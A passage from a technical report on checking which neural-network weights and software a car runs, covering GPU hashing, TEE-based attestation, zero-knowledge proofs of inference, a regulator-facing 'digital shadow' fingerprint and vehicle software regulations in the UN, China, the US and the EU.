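Hashing the model's memory again can reveal a bit that flipped after loading, which the hash from loading time cannot. Gan and Ghodsi developed Sentry, a program that calculates the hash on the GPU, where the weights already are. Normal SHA-256 processes a file in order, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Sentry divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes (12,208 blocks for the invented detector), hashes many of them at once, and combines the hashes in pairs, as in a transparency log. The result differs from a normal SHA-256 hash, so the maker has to calculate the reference value in the same way.

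In most tests, the fastest version of this method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the workstation's main processor. The advantage was smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The method needs little extra memory, about 4 MB for a 270 MB image classifier. It can also calculate a hash for each layer, which would help engineers locate a change. Four types of GPU gave identical hashes. Many car computers use specialised accelerators other than GPUs, and their main processors would still have to do the hashing.

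Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to catch tampering before the weights reach the GPU. A car could repeat the check while driving to catch later changes. Spoczynski and Melara include repeated checks in their design, and their sample command runs one every 30 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 420 metres in that time. As with repeated checks of firmware, an attacker could restore the original weights before each check. More frequent checks would also leave the accelerator less time to run the driving model.

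Malicious software on the GPU could defeat the checking program by reporting the right hash without calculating it. Spoczynski and Melara's design does not yet prevent this, but they plan to rely on a future Intel technology that extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the main processor to the GPU.

### Proving a fact about the model

A correct hash shows which model the car has loaded, but not how well that model performs. Property attestation provides signed evidence for a specific statement, such as a model's accuracy on a named set of test images. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the test inside a TEE. A protected program hashes the model and the test set, measures the accuracy, and has the hardware sign both hashes together with the result.

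A supplier could prove a detector's accuracy without showing the carmaker the weights by having a protected program test the detector and sign the result. The carmaker checks the signature and the test set's hash, and decides whether it trusts the program to measure accuracy. Each car then only has to prove that it loaded a model with the same hash as the one tested. The hashes match only if the supplier tested the compiled file that the car uses, not the original weights.

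Hashing and attestation added 1.2 seconds (0.17%) to an 11.4-minute test of an image classifier with 9.2 million weights. The statement is only as useful as the test set. A backdoored model can still score well, and so can a model that the supplier trained on the test images. The carmaker could prevent such training by choosing the test images after the supplier has committed to the model's hash.

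Laminator's tests used only the main processor, which is too slow for large networks. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a GPU. It isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and connects it to an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can provide evidence about its own hardware and firmware. The final evidence covers both the main processor and the GPU.

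In measurements on three language models answering a multiple-choice test, hashing and attestation took up 0.9% to 2.5% of the total time when the questions were in protected memory. The share rose to between 7.7% and 11.2% when the questions stayed on disk, because the system then had to hash each one as it read it so that no one could swap questions after the check.

PAL\*M can also prove that a quantised model came from particular original weights, which is close to what Liu and Tsai suggested for builds that outsiders cannot repeat. Proving this added 39 seconds to a quantisation that took 774 seconds. Compilation for a car's chip would be harder to prove this way, because a compiler such as TensorRT times its options on the chip itself, so that chip would need a suitable TEE. PAL\*M is not designed to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

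### Tying an output to the model

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether a particular detection came from the approved model. Laminator can sign the hashes of an input, a model and the resulting output together. For the smaller image classifier, calculating one output took 5.8 milliseconds, and the hardware attestation took another 27.4. In a car that receives an image every 33 milliseconds, the two steps would take up about the whole interval between images. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98 milliseconds per attestation in a cloud TEE, about three times that interval.

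Duddu and colleagues propose a faster method. The hardware attests a signing key once, and the protected program signs each result with that key. This reduced the time from 27.4 milliseconds to 4.4. Their table lists the remaining overhead for this classifier as 0.30%, but the times in the table give about 30%. Nearly all of that overhead came from rehashing the 37 MB model for every image, which a car could avoid by keeping the model in protected memory. The car could also sign each second's results together.

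Such a signature does not rule out interference inside the TEE. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the protected program to replace the output just before the program signs it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called EVOLVE. A modified compiler changes the program so that nearly every memory write goes through a small monitor, as does every call to a function whose address the program determines at run time.

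Suppose a car has releases 7 and 8 of the hypothetical detector in memory at once, as it might in shadow mode. If the verifier requests a result from release 8, the monitor allows only release 8's code and its assigned library code to write the output. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the model started, whether it finished, whether all writes were allowed and whether all calls were allowed. If release 7 tries to write the output, the monitor blocks the attempt and records a violation. The hardware then authenticates the input, the output and the flags together. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags show success.

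EVOLVE increased the time per request by an average of 7% for decision trees, while small neural networks took 2.13 times as long. The largest absolute increase was 1.9 milliseconds, but these models were far smaller than a driving model. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so monitoring a vision network that wrote a million intermediate values per image would take about half a second per image. EVOLVE also cannot monitor writes that take place on a GPU.

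Some attacks remain possible even on the main processor. The monitor's rules protect the input, the output and the flags but do not cover the weights, so a maker would have to keep the weights in read-only memory. The monitor would miss a flipped bit because no program writes it. The evidence also does not show that the output is correct. Jin and colleagues likewise note that proving a chatbot's safety filter ran does not prove its answer is safe.

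### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

An attacker who extracts a TEE's hardware key can forge its output evidence. A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics rather than a hardware key. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the network, expresses the calculation as additions and multiplications, and computes a proof that every step was correct. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment and the output. A prover that used different weights could not produce a valid proof.

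Computing the proof takes far longer than running the network. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists proving times for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights. The zkCNN system took 88.3 seconds to prove one classification, and the newer zkPyTorch takes 2.2 seconds. At that faster rate, one camera delivering 30 images a second would need 66 seconds of proving for every second of video. The invented detector has almost seven times as many weights as VGG-16, and a car has several cameras.

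*zkComposer* (2026) found that adding computing power stopped reducing one existing system's proving time beyond 16 parallel threads. For language models the size of GPT-2, *NanoZK* (2026) lists proving times from earlier systems that range from 15.8 seconds to 67 minutes. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, found none that sold such proofs, and rated the technique "Requires R&D".

A car therefore cannot prove each detection as it drives, but someone could prove a few of them later. One camera records 300 images in the last ten seconds before a crash. Proving the detections for all of them would take 11 minutes at 2.2 seconds each, if the car had saved the images and outputs. The proof would be useful to a court or investigator if the carmaker wants to keep the weights secret from them. The carmaker would not need it, because it has the weights and can run the images again. The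 proof would not show that the saved images came from the camera, or that the car acted on the detector's output.

### What has run on which hardware

None of the papers on these methods reports a test on automotive hardware.

| Method | Hardware in the tests | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model token | Microcontroller | Detectors of unusual sounds, most under 641 kB |
| Hashing on the accelerator (Sentry) | Workstation and data-centre GPUs | Image and language models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights |
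| Property attestation (Laminator) | Server processor | Classifiers with up to 14.7 million weights |
| Property attestation (PAL\*M) | Server processor and data-centre GPU | Language models with up to 8 billion weights |
| Output lineage (EVOLVE) | Server processor | Decision trees and small neural networks of up to 29 MB |
| Zero-knowledge proofs listed in *NanoZK* | Ordinary processors and a data-centre GPU | Language models the size of GPT-2 |

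The microcontroller is closest to a small ECU, but most of its models were less than a hundredth the size of the invented detector. Laminator, PAL\*M and EVOLVE all use Intel server technology. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a newer TEE, also has the features EVOLVE needs. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* notes this architecture is meant for high-performance processors, so it might suit a driving computer but not a brake controller. PAL\*M also needs an accelerator that can provide evidence about itself.

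A carmaker could ask suppliers to use property attestation on their own servers before a release, since this does not depend on the car's hardware. In the car, hashing the weights when the model loads is the easiest method to add, because any processor that can run the measured code can do it.

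## Comparing the car's software fingerprint with its twin's

A regulator that wants to check a car's software usually has nothing to compare it with, because only the maker knows what each computer should hold. Makers don't like to share copies, because sharing them would expose their intellectual property and could help attackers find flaws. Kaster designed the digital shadow, a single fingerprint of all the software in a car, to let a regulator check the software without a copy. The car and its twin each calculate this fingerprint, and the regulator checks whether the two match.

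Kaster's example is a US regulator that checks 284 million vehicles, each with 65 ECUs, twice a year. It would have to check about 100 million ECUs a day, so one short value per car is far more practical than 65. The maker could instead give the regulator answers calculated in advance, but the next software update would make them useless.

### One hash for a whole car

The first version uses a tree of hashes, like a transparency log, but the tree follows the car's network. The telematics unit is at the top, with gateways below it, then the controllers for each part of the car, then the small ECUs. An ECU with nothing below it hashes its memory and sends the hash to its parent. A parent with memory M and n ECUs directly below it calculates

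h = H(H(M) ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

where h₁ to hₙ are the values from the ECUs below, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. The value at the top, or root, is the digital shadow.

Suppose a car has only a gateway, a brake controller and a driving computer, each with three numbers in memory. A toy hash starts with the first number, then for each later number multiplies the result by 31, adds that number and keeps the remainder after division by 997. For the brake controller's 7, 30 and 22, this gives 247 and then 700. The gateway hashes its own memory to 760, then hashes 760, 700 and the driving computer's 785 together to get the root.

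| | Memory | Value before the change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's own memory | 12, 5, 40 | 760 | 760 |
| Brake controller | 7, 30, 22 | 700 | 700 |
| Driving computer | 41, 8, 19 | 785 | 821 |
| Root (whole car) | | 110 | 146 |

A single one-byte weight in the driving computer changes from 41 to 40. This changes the driving computer's value and therefore the root, so the regulator sees a root of 146 from the car and 110 from the twin. To find the cause, the maker can request each parent's values and follow the mismatch down to the driving computer.

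### How a recorded answer defeats the first version

The regulator sends a nonce with each request, but the nonce isn't included in the hash, so the car's correct answer stays the same until the next update. Malicious software on the invented driving computer only has to store the number 785 and send it to the gateway whenever a request arrives. Anyone with a copy of the software can also calculate the right value. Because the regulator obtains the maker's answer first, an attacker on the network can copy that answer and send it back as the car's.

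Regulators already face this kind of fraud. *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*, from California's Bureau of Automotive Repair, explains that during the state's emissions test the engine computer reports its program's name and a calibration verification number calculated from the program. The inspector can therefore detect altered software without seeing the program itself. The bureau's *Illegal Software Modifications Detected During Smog Check Inspections* announced that, from July 2021, cars with unapproved software would fail until their owners restored a legal version.

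Kaster considers this number weak protection because it is a simple checksum, and a determined attacker can write different software with the same one. Some test stations instead connect a simulator that responds in place of the car's computer. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* for new inspection equipment, the Bureau of Automotive Repair expects these devices to become "indistinguishable" from a real computer by communication alone, so the new equipment also analyses the electrical signals. A disciplinary decision from the Bureau (2026) describes another test, in which the inspector raises the engine speed. If other readings, such as manifold pressure, do not change, they probably come from a simulator.

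### The improved version

Kaster's second version replaces the hashes with MACs and makes the correct answer different each time:

1. The regulator asks the maker for the car's current network address.
2. It picks a random starting point s, signs it and sends it to the car.
3. The telematics unit checks the signature, makes sure that the car is in a safe state and passes s down the tree.
4. Each ECU calculates a MAC of its memory with its own secret key, starting at position s, continuing to the end and then wrapping round to the beginning.
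5. Each parent combines its own MAC with those from below, and the telematics unit sends the result to the regulator.
6. Only now does the regulator send s to the maker, whose twin repeats the calculation with the same keys.
7. The regulator compares the two results.

For an ECU with key K and N memory cells, M[1] to M[N], step 4 is

m = MAC(K; M[s] ‖ M[s + 1] ‖ … ‖ M[N] ‖ M[1] ‖ … ‖ M[s − 1])

and a parent then calculates MAC(K; m ‖ m₁ ‖ … ‖ mₙ) from its own value and those of the ECUs below it.

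| Change | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| A secret key for each ECU | Calculating the answer from a copy of the software |
| A random starting point | Sending an answer recorded during an earlier check |
| The maker answers after the car | Copying the maker's answer and sending it as the car's |
| Signed requests | Asking the car in advance for the answer at every starting point |

The check needs both the key and a random starting point. If the starting point were fixed, the answer would never change, so a recording of an earlier answer would still pass. The key is needed because anyone with the software could otherwise calculate the answer for a new starting point. In the toy example, starting at the driving computer's second number changes the answer from 785 to 342, but anyone who knows all three numbers can calculate that too.

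A small ECU has about a million possible starting points, and two checks a year for 25 years would use 50 of them. If an attacker had recorded all 50 answers, there would be a 0.005% chance that the next check reused one of those starting points.

Kaster describes a more ambitious attack, in which someone removes an ECU from the car and requests the answer for every starting point. A million 16-byte answers would take up only 16 MB, but collecting them would take more than five years at the 165 seconds per answer that Kaster lists for one brake controller. The controller might be about ten times faster on a bench, where it runs no other tasks. The next update would make the collected answers useless. Kaster also suggests that critical ECUs check the regulator's signature themselves instead of relying on the telematics unit.

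However, the regulator's signature covers only the starting point, not the car's identification number, the recipient or the time, and the regulator sends the same signed message first to the car and then to the maker. An attacker who intercepts the message on its way to the car might be able to forward it to the maker, obtain the twin's answer and return that to the regulator. That would defeat the purpose of having the maker answer last. The regulator could prevent this by signing those details too, and the maker could prevent it by accepting requests only over a connection that proves who is asking.

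### Showing that the software is in use

A correct fingerprint shows only that the right software is somewhere in the car. An owner could keep the original engine controller in the boot and plug it in only for inspections. Kaster therefore also has each ECU report its total running time and its fault codes, which are the records it makes when it detects a problem such as a disconnected sensor. If the gateway has run for 1,200 hours and the engine controller for three hours, somebody has probably swapped the controller.

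These data are left out of the fingerprint because the twin cannot predict running times to the second, and even a small difference would completely change the hash. Each ECU encrypts its data with its own key. Kaster wants the regulator to check that the times roughly agree, but only the maker's twin has the keys to decrypt them, so the regulator has to rely on the maker for this too.

An attacker can also leave the original ECU connected and add a second one that controls the car. The original then has a correct fingerprint and a plausible running time. It should record faults if it stops receiving signals from the brakes or engine, but the attacker could simulate those signals, as the dishonest test stations do. Kaster also proposes that the twin check for unusual behaviour. That requires more than a record of the software, and Kaster acknowledges that a twin may not track fault codes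 accurately.

### Measured times and data volumes

Kaster set a 30-minute limit for a check and compiled times for 14 combinations of chip and ECU. Some of the times were measured on ECUs with production software, and others assume that the ECU can spend 10% of its computing time on the check. The table lists seven of the 14.

| Computer | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | 8 MB | 11 seconds |
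| Anti-lock brake controller | 4 MB | 165 seconds |
| Stability controller | 8 MB | 330 seconds |
| Vision computer | 2 GB | 134 seconds |
| Vehicle computer (NXP) | 24 GB | 25 minutes |
| Vehicle computer (Renesas) | 32 GB | 36 minutes |
| Infotainment system | 32 GB | 55 minutes |

The ECUs work in parallel, so the whole check takes about as long as the slowest one. Combining the results adds roughly a second, even in a tree with ten levels. A car with all 14 ECUs would need 55 minutes, compared with 137 if they were checked one after another, but 55 minutes is still almost twice Kaster's limit. Many drives are shorter than 55 minutes, so the car might have to finish the check while parked.

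A slow check also gives malicious software time to hide. If it is already running, it could stay in memory that the ECU has not read yet, then move to memory that the ECU has already read and restore the original bytes in its old location.

The regulator needs little storage or bandwidth. Kaster estimates 6.4 GB for the database, 1.5 GB a day for messages to and from cars, and between 120 MB and 3 GB a day for exchanges with makers, depending on whether the regulator groups its requests. The dissertation gives 1.51 million cars a day, while its formula yields 1.56 million. The difference hardly matters when the limit was a terabyte a day. The estimates leave out the running times and fault codes, which would add about 1.6 GB a day at 16 bytes per ECU.

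The makers have more work to do because every ECU has its own key, so a twin cannot reuse a result from another car with the same software. If every car had all 14 computers, the makers' servers would have to process about 140 petabytes a day. At one gigabyte per second per processor core, this would occupy roughly 1,700 cores around the clock. An industry could afford that, but Kaster's estimates do not include this computing.

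### Trust in the maker's twin

In Kaster's scheme, the regulator trusts the maker to supply the car's current address, keep an accurate twin, calculate the fingerprint correctly and deliver it. This is a lot of trust to place in a company it is supposed to supervise. If the maker installs illegal software and records it in the twin, the fingerprints match. Kaster suggests using digital shadows to find devices that defeat emissions controls. A shadow could expose a device that an owner added, but not one that the maker built in.

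A dishonest maker could answer the regulator's request without involving the car. It has the software and all the keys, and it tells the regulator where to send the request. It could give the address of one of its own servers, and the regulator would unknowingly compare the twin with itself. To prevent this, the regulator could send some requests through a device plugged into the car during an inspection.

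The keys are also a target for thieves. At 65 keys per car, the US fleet would need about 18 billion keys, which at 16 bytes each would fit on a single hard drive. Someone who stole one maker's keys and software could produce valid responses for any of its cars. Kaster lets each maker decide how to create the keys and copy them to the twin. A maker could keep them in hardware that calculates MACs but never releases a key. It could also use the keys only for this comparison, so that a thief could not use them to forge messages between ECUs.

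Even if the maker is honest, a match doesn't show how well the software drives, because the car and its twin can have the same faulty release. Kaster considered testing cars by sending them new driving problems to solve, but expects an advanced twin to already receive enough data about what the car perceives for a remote service to judge the car's decisions.

### When an unaltered car fails

A twin can also be wrong about a car that nobody has tampered with. A garage may have fitted a replacement ECU with a different key and a running time of zero, or an update may have reached only the car or only the twin's record. The maker has to exclude memory that changes in normal use from the check, such as the values an engine controller learns as the engine wears. Healthy cars will fail the check if it excludes too little, but excluding too much gives an attacker memory that the check doesn't cover.

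Combining all the ECUs into one fingerprint makes the problem worse, because a single wrong entry causes a mismatch for the whole car. Suppose the twin's record is right for 99.9% of ECUs and the errors are independent. The chance that all 65 entries for a car are right is 0.999^65, or about 94%. The other 6% would fail, almost 100,000 cars a day in Kaster's example, and tampered cars would be hard to find among them.

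A regulator therefore needs a way to resolve mismatches before it bans a car from the road. The maker can first find the ECU responsible and check for recent repairs and updates. The trade publication SEMA News reports that California sends disputed software results to state-run referee centres. Some modifications are legal there, so a car's software can differ from the maker's and still comply with the law.

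### Weights in an accelerator's memory

Kaster's scheme covers the stored software but not the contents of working memory, which change too fast for a twin to reproduce. The fingerprints could therefore match even if the accelerator runs a different network from the one in storage.

Weights are an exception to Kaster's objection, because they should not change while the network is loaded. A maker could extend the tree by treating the accelerator as one more computer below the driving computer. Protected code would calculate a MAC of the loaded weights, and the twin would do the same with its copy. The twin would have to process the weights in the exact order in which the accelerator stores them, and the protected code would need access to the accelerator's memory, which some chips may not allow.

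Checking the hypothetical detector's 100 MB would take 7 to 10 seconds at the speeds Kaster lists for the largest computers. The maker could therefore check the model on every drive and leave the rest of the software for the half-yearly check.

### Reference values from outside the maker

The regulator would depend less on the maker if someone else supplied the reference values. An independent laboratory could test each release and publish the hashes of its files. California's regulator instead collected program names and verification numbers from inspected cars, starting in 2015, according to SEMA News. If 40,000 cars of one variant report the same number and one reports a different number, that car is worth inspecting. This method needs no cooperation from the maker, but it would not reveal illegal software that the maker had installed in every car.

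Neither method works with Kaster's improved fingerprint. Because each ECU has its own key, two cars with identical software produce different results, and nobody can compare either result with a published hash. The laboratory would need both the software and the keys, which would make it as attractive to attackers as the maker is. The alternative is ordinary attestation, in which each ECU signs a plain hash of its software together with the regulator's nonce. The regulator could compare this hash with one from a laboratory, other cars or a public log, and verification would no longer require secret keys outside the car. Signing is slower, but that matters little for a check done twice a year.

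A public log could also help expose a special version made for one car, but it would have to list individual files, because there are far too many combinations of ECUs and versions to list every possible root. Unencrypted hashes reveal which version a car has, so the car would have to encrypt them for the regulator.

*SPARK* (Hellemans, El Kassem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a car's software without revealing its versions or keeping a twin of each car. Each gateway has a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip, with a signing key that works only while the gateway's software is in an approved state. The gateway checks the ECUs below it and does not share their evidence. Another car or a roadside unit can verify the gateway's signature without learning what software the car has. If a check fails, an authority with a tracing key can identify the device responsible.

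Each ECU's key is linked to its gateway's key, so a compromised gateway cannot replace a failed ECU's evidence with evidence from a healthy ECU elsewhere. Hellemans and colleagues built a prototype with a real security chip and four small computers similar to those in cars. *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) also covers attestation that protects privacy, but for groups of devices without a fixed hierarchy, which are more like a fleet than the network inside one car.

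SPARK would let a regulator check a car without asking the maker each time. But as long as only the maker knows the legitimate configuration, the maker still decides which software counts as approved.

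## What vehicle regulations require

A regulator that compares each car with its digital twin exists only in Kaster's proposal. The main vehicle rules in Europe, China and the United States require neither attestation of a car's software nor tests on a digital twin. They mostly govern which procedures a manufacturer follows, which records it keeps and when it must tell an authority about a change.

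The most detailed rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries adopt them under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, the UK and Japan have joined but the US and China have not. The members use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it, and they recognise one another's approvals.

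### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires a vehicle maker to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the system, issues a certificate valid for up to three years, and tests a vehicle to see whether the maker has done what it documented.

The regulation defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". It doesn't mention neural networks, but weights are digital data, so new weights are a software update.

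The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. For example, R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to the steering rules in Regulation 79, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules. For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes or simple checksums. Inspectors must be able to read the RXSWIN through the diagnostic port, or the software versions if the car doesn't store the RXSWIN.

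This check is much weaker than attestation, because the RXSWIN is a label the maker assigns, not a measurement of the software in the car. The maker has to protect it against unauthorised changes and be able to verify that a component's software versions agree with it, but the regulation doesn't prescribe how. If malicious software altered the weights but not the label, an inspector who read only the label wouldn't detect the change. The maker is also required to change the RXSWIN only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two releases with different weights can have the same one.

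The requirements for protecting updates are similarly general. Makers must "reasonably prevent" anyone from compromising an update, and the text does not mention signatures, release counters or separate repositories. Uptane is one way to comply. For over-the-air updates, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if installation fails, and it must have enough power for either. If an update requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

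The RXSWIN was optional under the original regulation, but the 01 series of amendments makes it mandatory. According to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), the series has been binding since 4 June 2026. Under the interpretation that the UN working group discussed that month, every approval that a maker assesses during an update to registered cars needs an RXSWIN, unless the maker plans no updates for the approved system.

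The change is incomplete because other UN regulations still need matching provisions. In September 2026 governments were still discussing proposals for the rules on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. Japan had also asked whether a manufacturer may make updates that affect an approval under a regulation that lacks these provisions.

### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a second management system, for cybersecurity. It covers a vehicle type from development until the last car of that type is off the road. The maker must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them, test the protection, and monitor cars after sale for attacks and new vulnerabilities. The maker must also report the results to the authority at least once a year.

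An annex lists threats that every maker must consider. Many of them resemble attacks on the invented detector: an employee abusing server access, software altered before the update process begins, a stolen signing key, a blocked update server, and a replayed message that returns an ECU to older software. The list doesn't name training data or driving models. Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, which includes poisoned training images, but they have to identify that risk themselves.

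The maker also has to collect and verify information from its suppliers and show how it manages the risks they bring. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers, for example through contracts. The UK has proposed separate approval for components, but initially only for those that draw power or read data through approved connections, which would exclude a driving computer that sends commands to the brakes.

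Makers must deal with vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation does not specify a number of days. An authority would have to decide whether delays like those with the PerfektBlue Bluetooth patches were reasonable.

Under Regulation 155, a vehicle can lose its approval if the maker loses its cybersecurity certificate or the certificate expires. But under the original Regulation 156, existing approvals stay valid when the update certificate expires.

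In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Regulation 156 followed a similar timetable, and since July 2026 it has also covered every new complete vehicle whose maker sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

### What the ISO standards add

The UN regulations set out what a carmaker must achieve, while two international standards describe how to organise the work. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, including a threat analysis method and the agreements that divide work between a carmaker and its suppliers. ISO 24089 covers software updates, with requirements for the organisation, the update servers, the functions in the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that delivers it.

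The Vehicle Certification Agency considers the requirements of Regulation 155 close to those of ISO/SAE 21434, and calls ISO 24089 the closest standard to Regulation 156. Non-mandatory UN guidance refers to ISO 24089 as support for showing compliance. Following the standards helps a manufacturer prepare for an audit, but it doesn't replace the approval or require a car to send evidence about its software to an outside verifier.

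### The invented update under the UN rules

Under Regulation 156, the maker of the hypothetical detector would have the following duties when it replaces release 7 with release 8:

| Duty | What it means for release 8 |
|---|---|
| Identify the target cars and check compatibility | List the cars of each hardware variant and compare their last known configuration with what release 8 needs |
| Assess the effect on approved systems | Find out whether the detector contributes to emergency braking or another approved function |
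| Record the software before and after | Enter the new version and integrity data for both compiled files in the register of each relevant RXSWIN |
| Document the purpose and validation | Record why the maker retrained the detector and confirm that release 8 passed its tests |
| Inform the user before installation | Explain the purpose, any changed functions, how long installation takes and which functions will be unavailable |
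| Inform the user afterwards | Report whether the installation succeeded |

A twin that records each car's software would help with the first duty, and tests on a simulating twin could support the fourth. The regulation lets the maker choose the method. It doesn't require the maker to announce every update to the authority, but authorities can ask to see the register and the list of target cars.

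Retrained weights are always a software update, but they may not need new approval. The maker has to consider whether release 8 changes a parameter that defines an approved system, adds or alters a function, or invalidates earlier test results. If the detector only draws pedestrians on the dashboard display, the maker can probably document the change and release it. If the detector triggers automatic emergency braking, it is less obvious whether the release needs approval. The camera, the speed range and the purpose of the function may not change, but a retrained network can respond differently to any image, including one of the test dummy in the braking test.

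The safest course is to repeat the approval tests and ask the authority whether the approval needs an extension. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid delay could instead argue that the function had not changed. Because the manufacturer makes the first assessment, the authority may not learn of a wrong assessment until a later audit or after an accident.

### Automated driving and evidence from simulation

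Existing rules mainly cover individual functions. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that can drive without a human ready to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), these rules require the maker to have a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is safe enough.

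The version for type approval, numbered 185 in the draft, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice. The World Forum also adopted a parallel text under a 1998 agreement that includes the US and China, but each country has to turn it into national law.

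The new rules accept simulation as evidence alongside track and road tests, provided that the methods are credible, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. They also require monitoring after release. The EU has had detailed conditions for such evidence since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. It assesses a simulation by five properties:

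| Property | Question about the simulation |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can it reproduce, and what are the risks of relying on it? |
| Accuracy | How closely do its results match physical measurements? |
| Correctness | Are its data and calculations sound? |
| Usability | Do the people who use it have the necessary training and procedures? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this driving system and the conditions in which it will drive? |

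The maker has to validate the simulation against physical tests and document where its results hold. A good match on dry roads doesn't justify using the simulation for snowy ones. These limits matter because a simulator can be too lenient in one situation and too strict in another, as the experiment with the small indoor car showed. The EU rules set no single figure for sufficient accuracy, so the maker proposes a standard and the authority judges it. A digital twin could meet these conditions, but so could a simulator that doesn't copy any particular car.

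### China's mandatory standards

China published two mandatory standards in August 2024, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates. They have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. Both require management systems like those in the UN regulations, but add more specific technical requirements and tests.

GB 44495 comes closest to requiring a mechanism that attestation depends on. The car's update system must protect its root of trust, bootloader and firmware against tampering, or refuse to start normally if someone has altered them. That amounts to a form of secure boot. The car must also authenticate the update server and check that the downloaded package is genuine and complete. The standard does not require the car to prove to anyone outside it which software started.

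Chinese authorities have also tightened control over individual updates. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator told makers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before release, and not to use updates to conceal defects. That April, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the ministry told makers to test driver-assistance functions thoroughly and obtain approval before changing them in cars already delivered. Authorities would therefore check Release 8 earlier in China than under the UN rules, where the maker first decides whether the update affects an approval.

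### The United States and the EU AI Act

In the US, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and need no federal safety approval before sale. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can test vehicles and investigate defects afterwards. No federal safety standard corresponds to UN Regulation 155 or 156, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

A maker that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA within five working days, and repairing the defect with an over-the-air update still counts as a recall. If release 8 made a good detector slightly better, the maker could send it without notice. If release 7 often failed to detect people in wheelchairs, that would probably be a safety defect, and release 8 would be the remedy. The maker would then tell NHTSA each quarter how many cars had received it. These figures come from the maker's own records, and no rule requires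 the cars to back them with cryptographic evidence.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles bars the sale of cars whose automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. Software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless such a company maintains or alters it after that date, so a single later update by a Chinese supplier could end the exemption. Attestation cannot show compliance because a hash identifies a file and not its developers, so the carmaker needs the origin records that the rule requires it to keep.

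The EU AI Act affects vehicles indirectly. It classes many safety components that use AI as high-risk and sets requirements for their training data, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 2, however, these requirements do not apply directly to AI covered by vehicle approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, the maker's duties for the pedestrian detector come mainly from type approval.

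### The dispute over stronger duties

Both UN management systems depend heavily on documents and interviews. Regulation 155 uses the word "attests" in a declaration the manufacturer signs about its own procedures. An authority can test sample vehicles but does not receive measurements from cars on the road.

Supporters of independent checks argue that a company should not be the only source of evidence about itself. Kaster's digital shadow would give a regulator some evidence from each car, and Ruter learned about remote access to its Yutong bus by running its own tests. After the automated driving rules were adopted, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, said governments should treat them as a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

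Even authorities can lack part of the evidence. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another country's authority had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK later joined Germany in a proposal on the subject.

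Associations of manufacturers and suppliers oppose the single-authority requirement. They expect that several authorities would approve the same management system, which would add paperwork, and they see unresolved legal problems if someone challenges a certificate. They would let authorities agree to accept one another's certificates, but an authority could refuse approval if it received too little information. The working group discussed the question in September 2026 but did not reach consensus.

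Trade secrets are a stronger argument against publishing software than against showing it to an authority. Regulations 155 and 156 already require makers and suppliers to disclose enough information for the necessary checks, and authorities must keep it confidential. It is less clear who else may see this information. Japan has asked whether authorities that did not grant the approval should have access to a maker's RXSWIN register.

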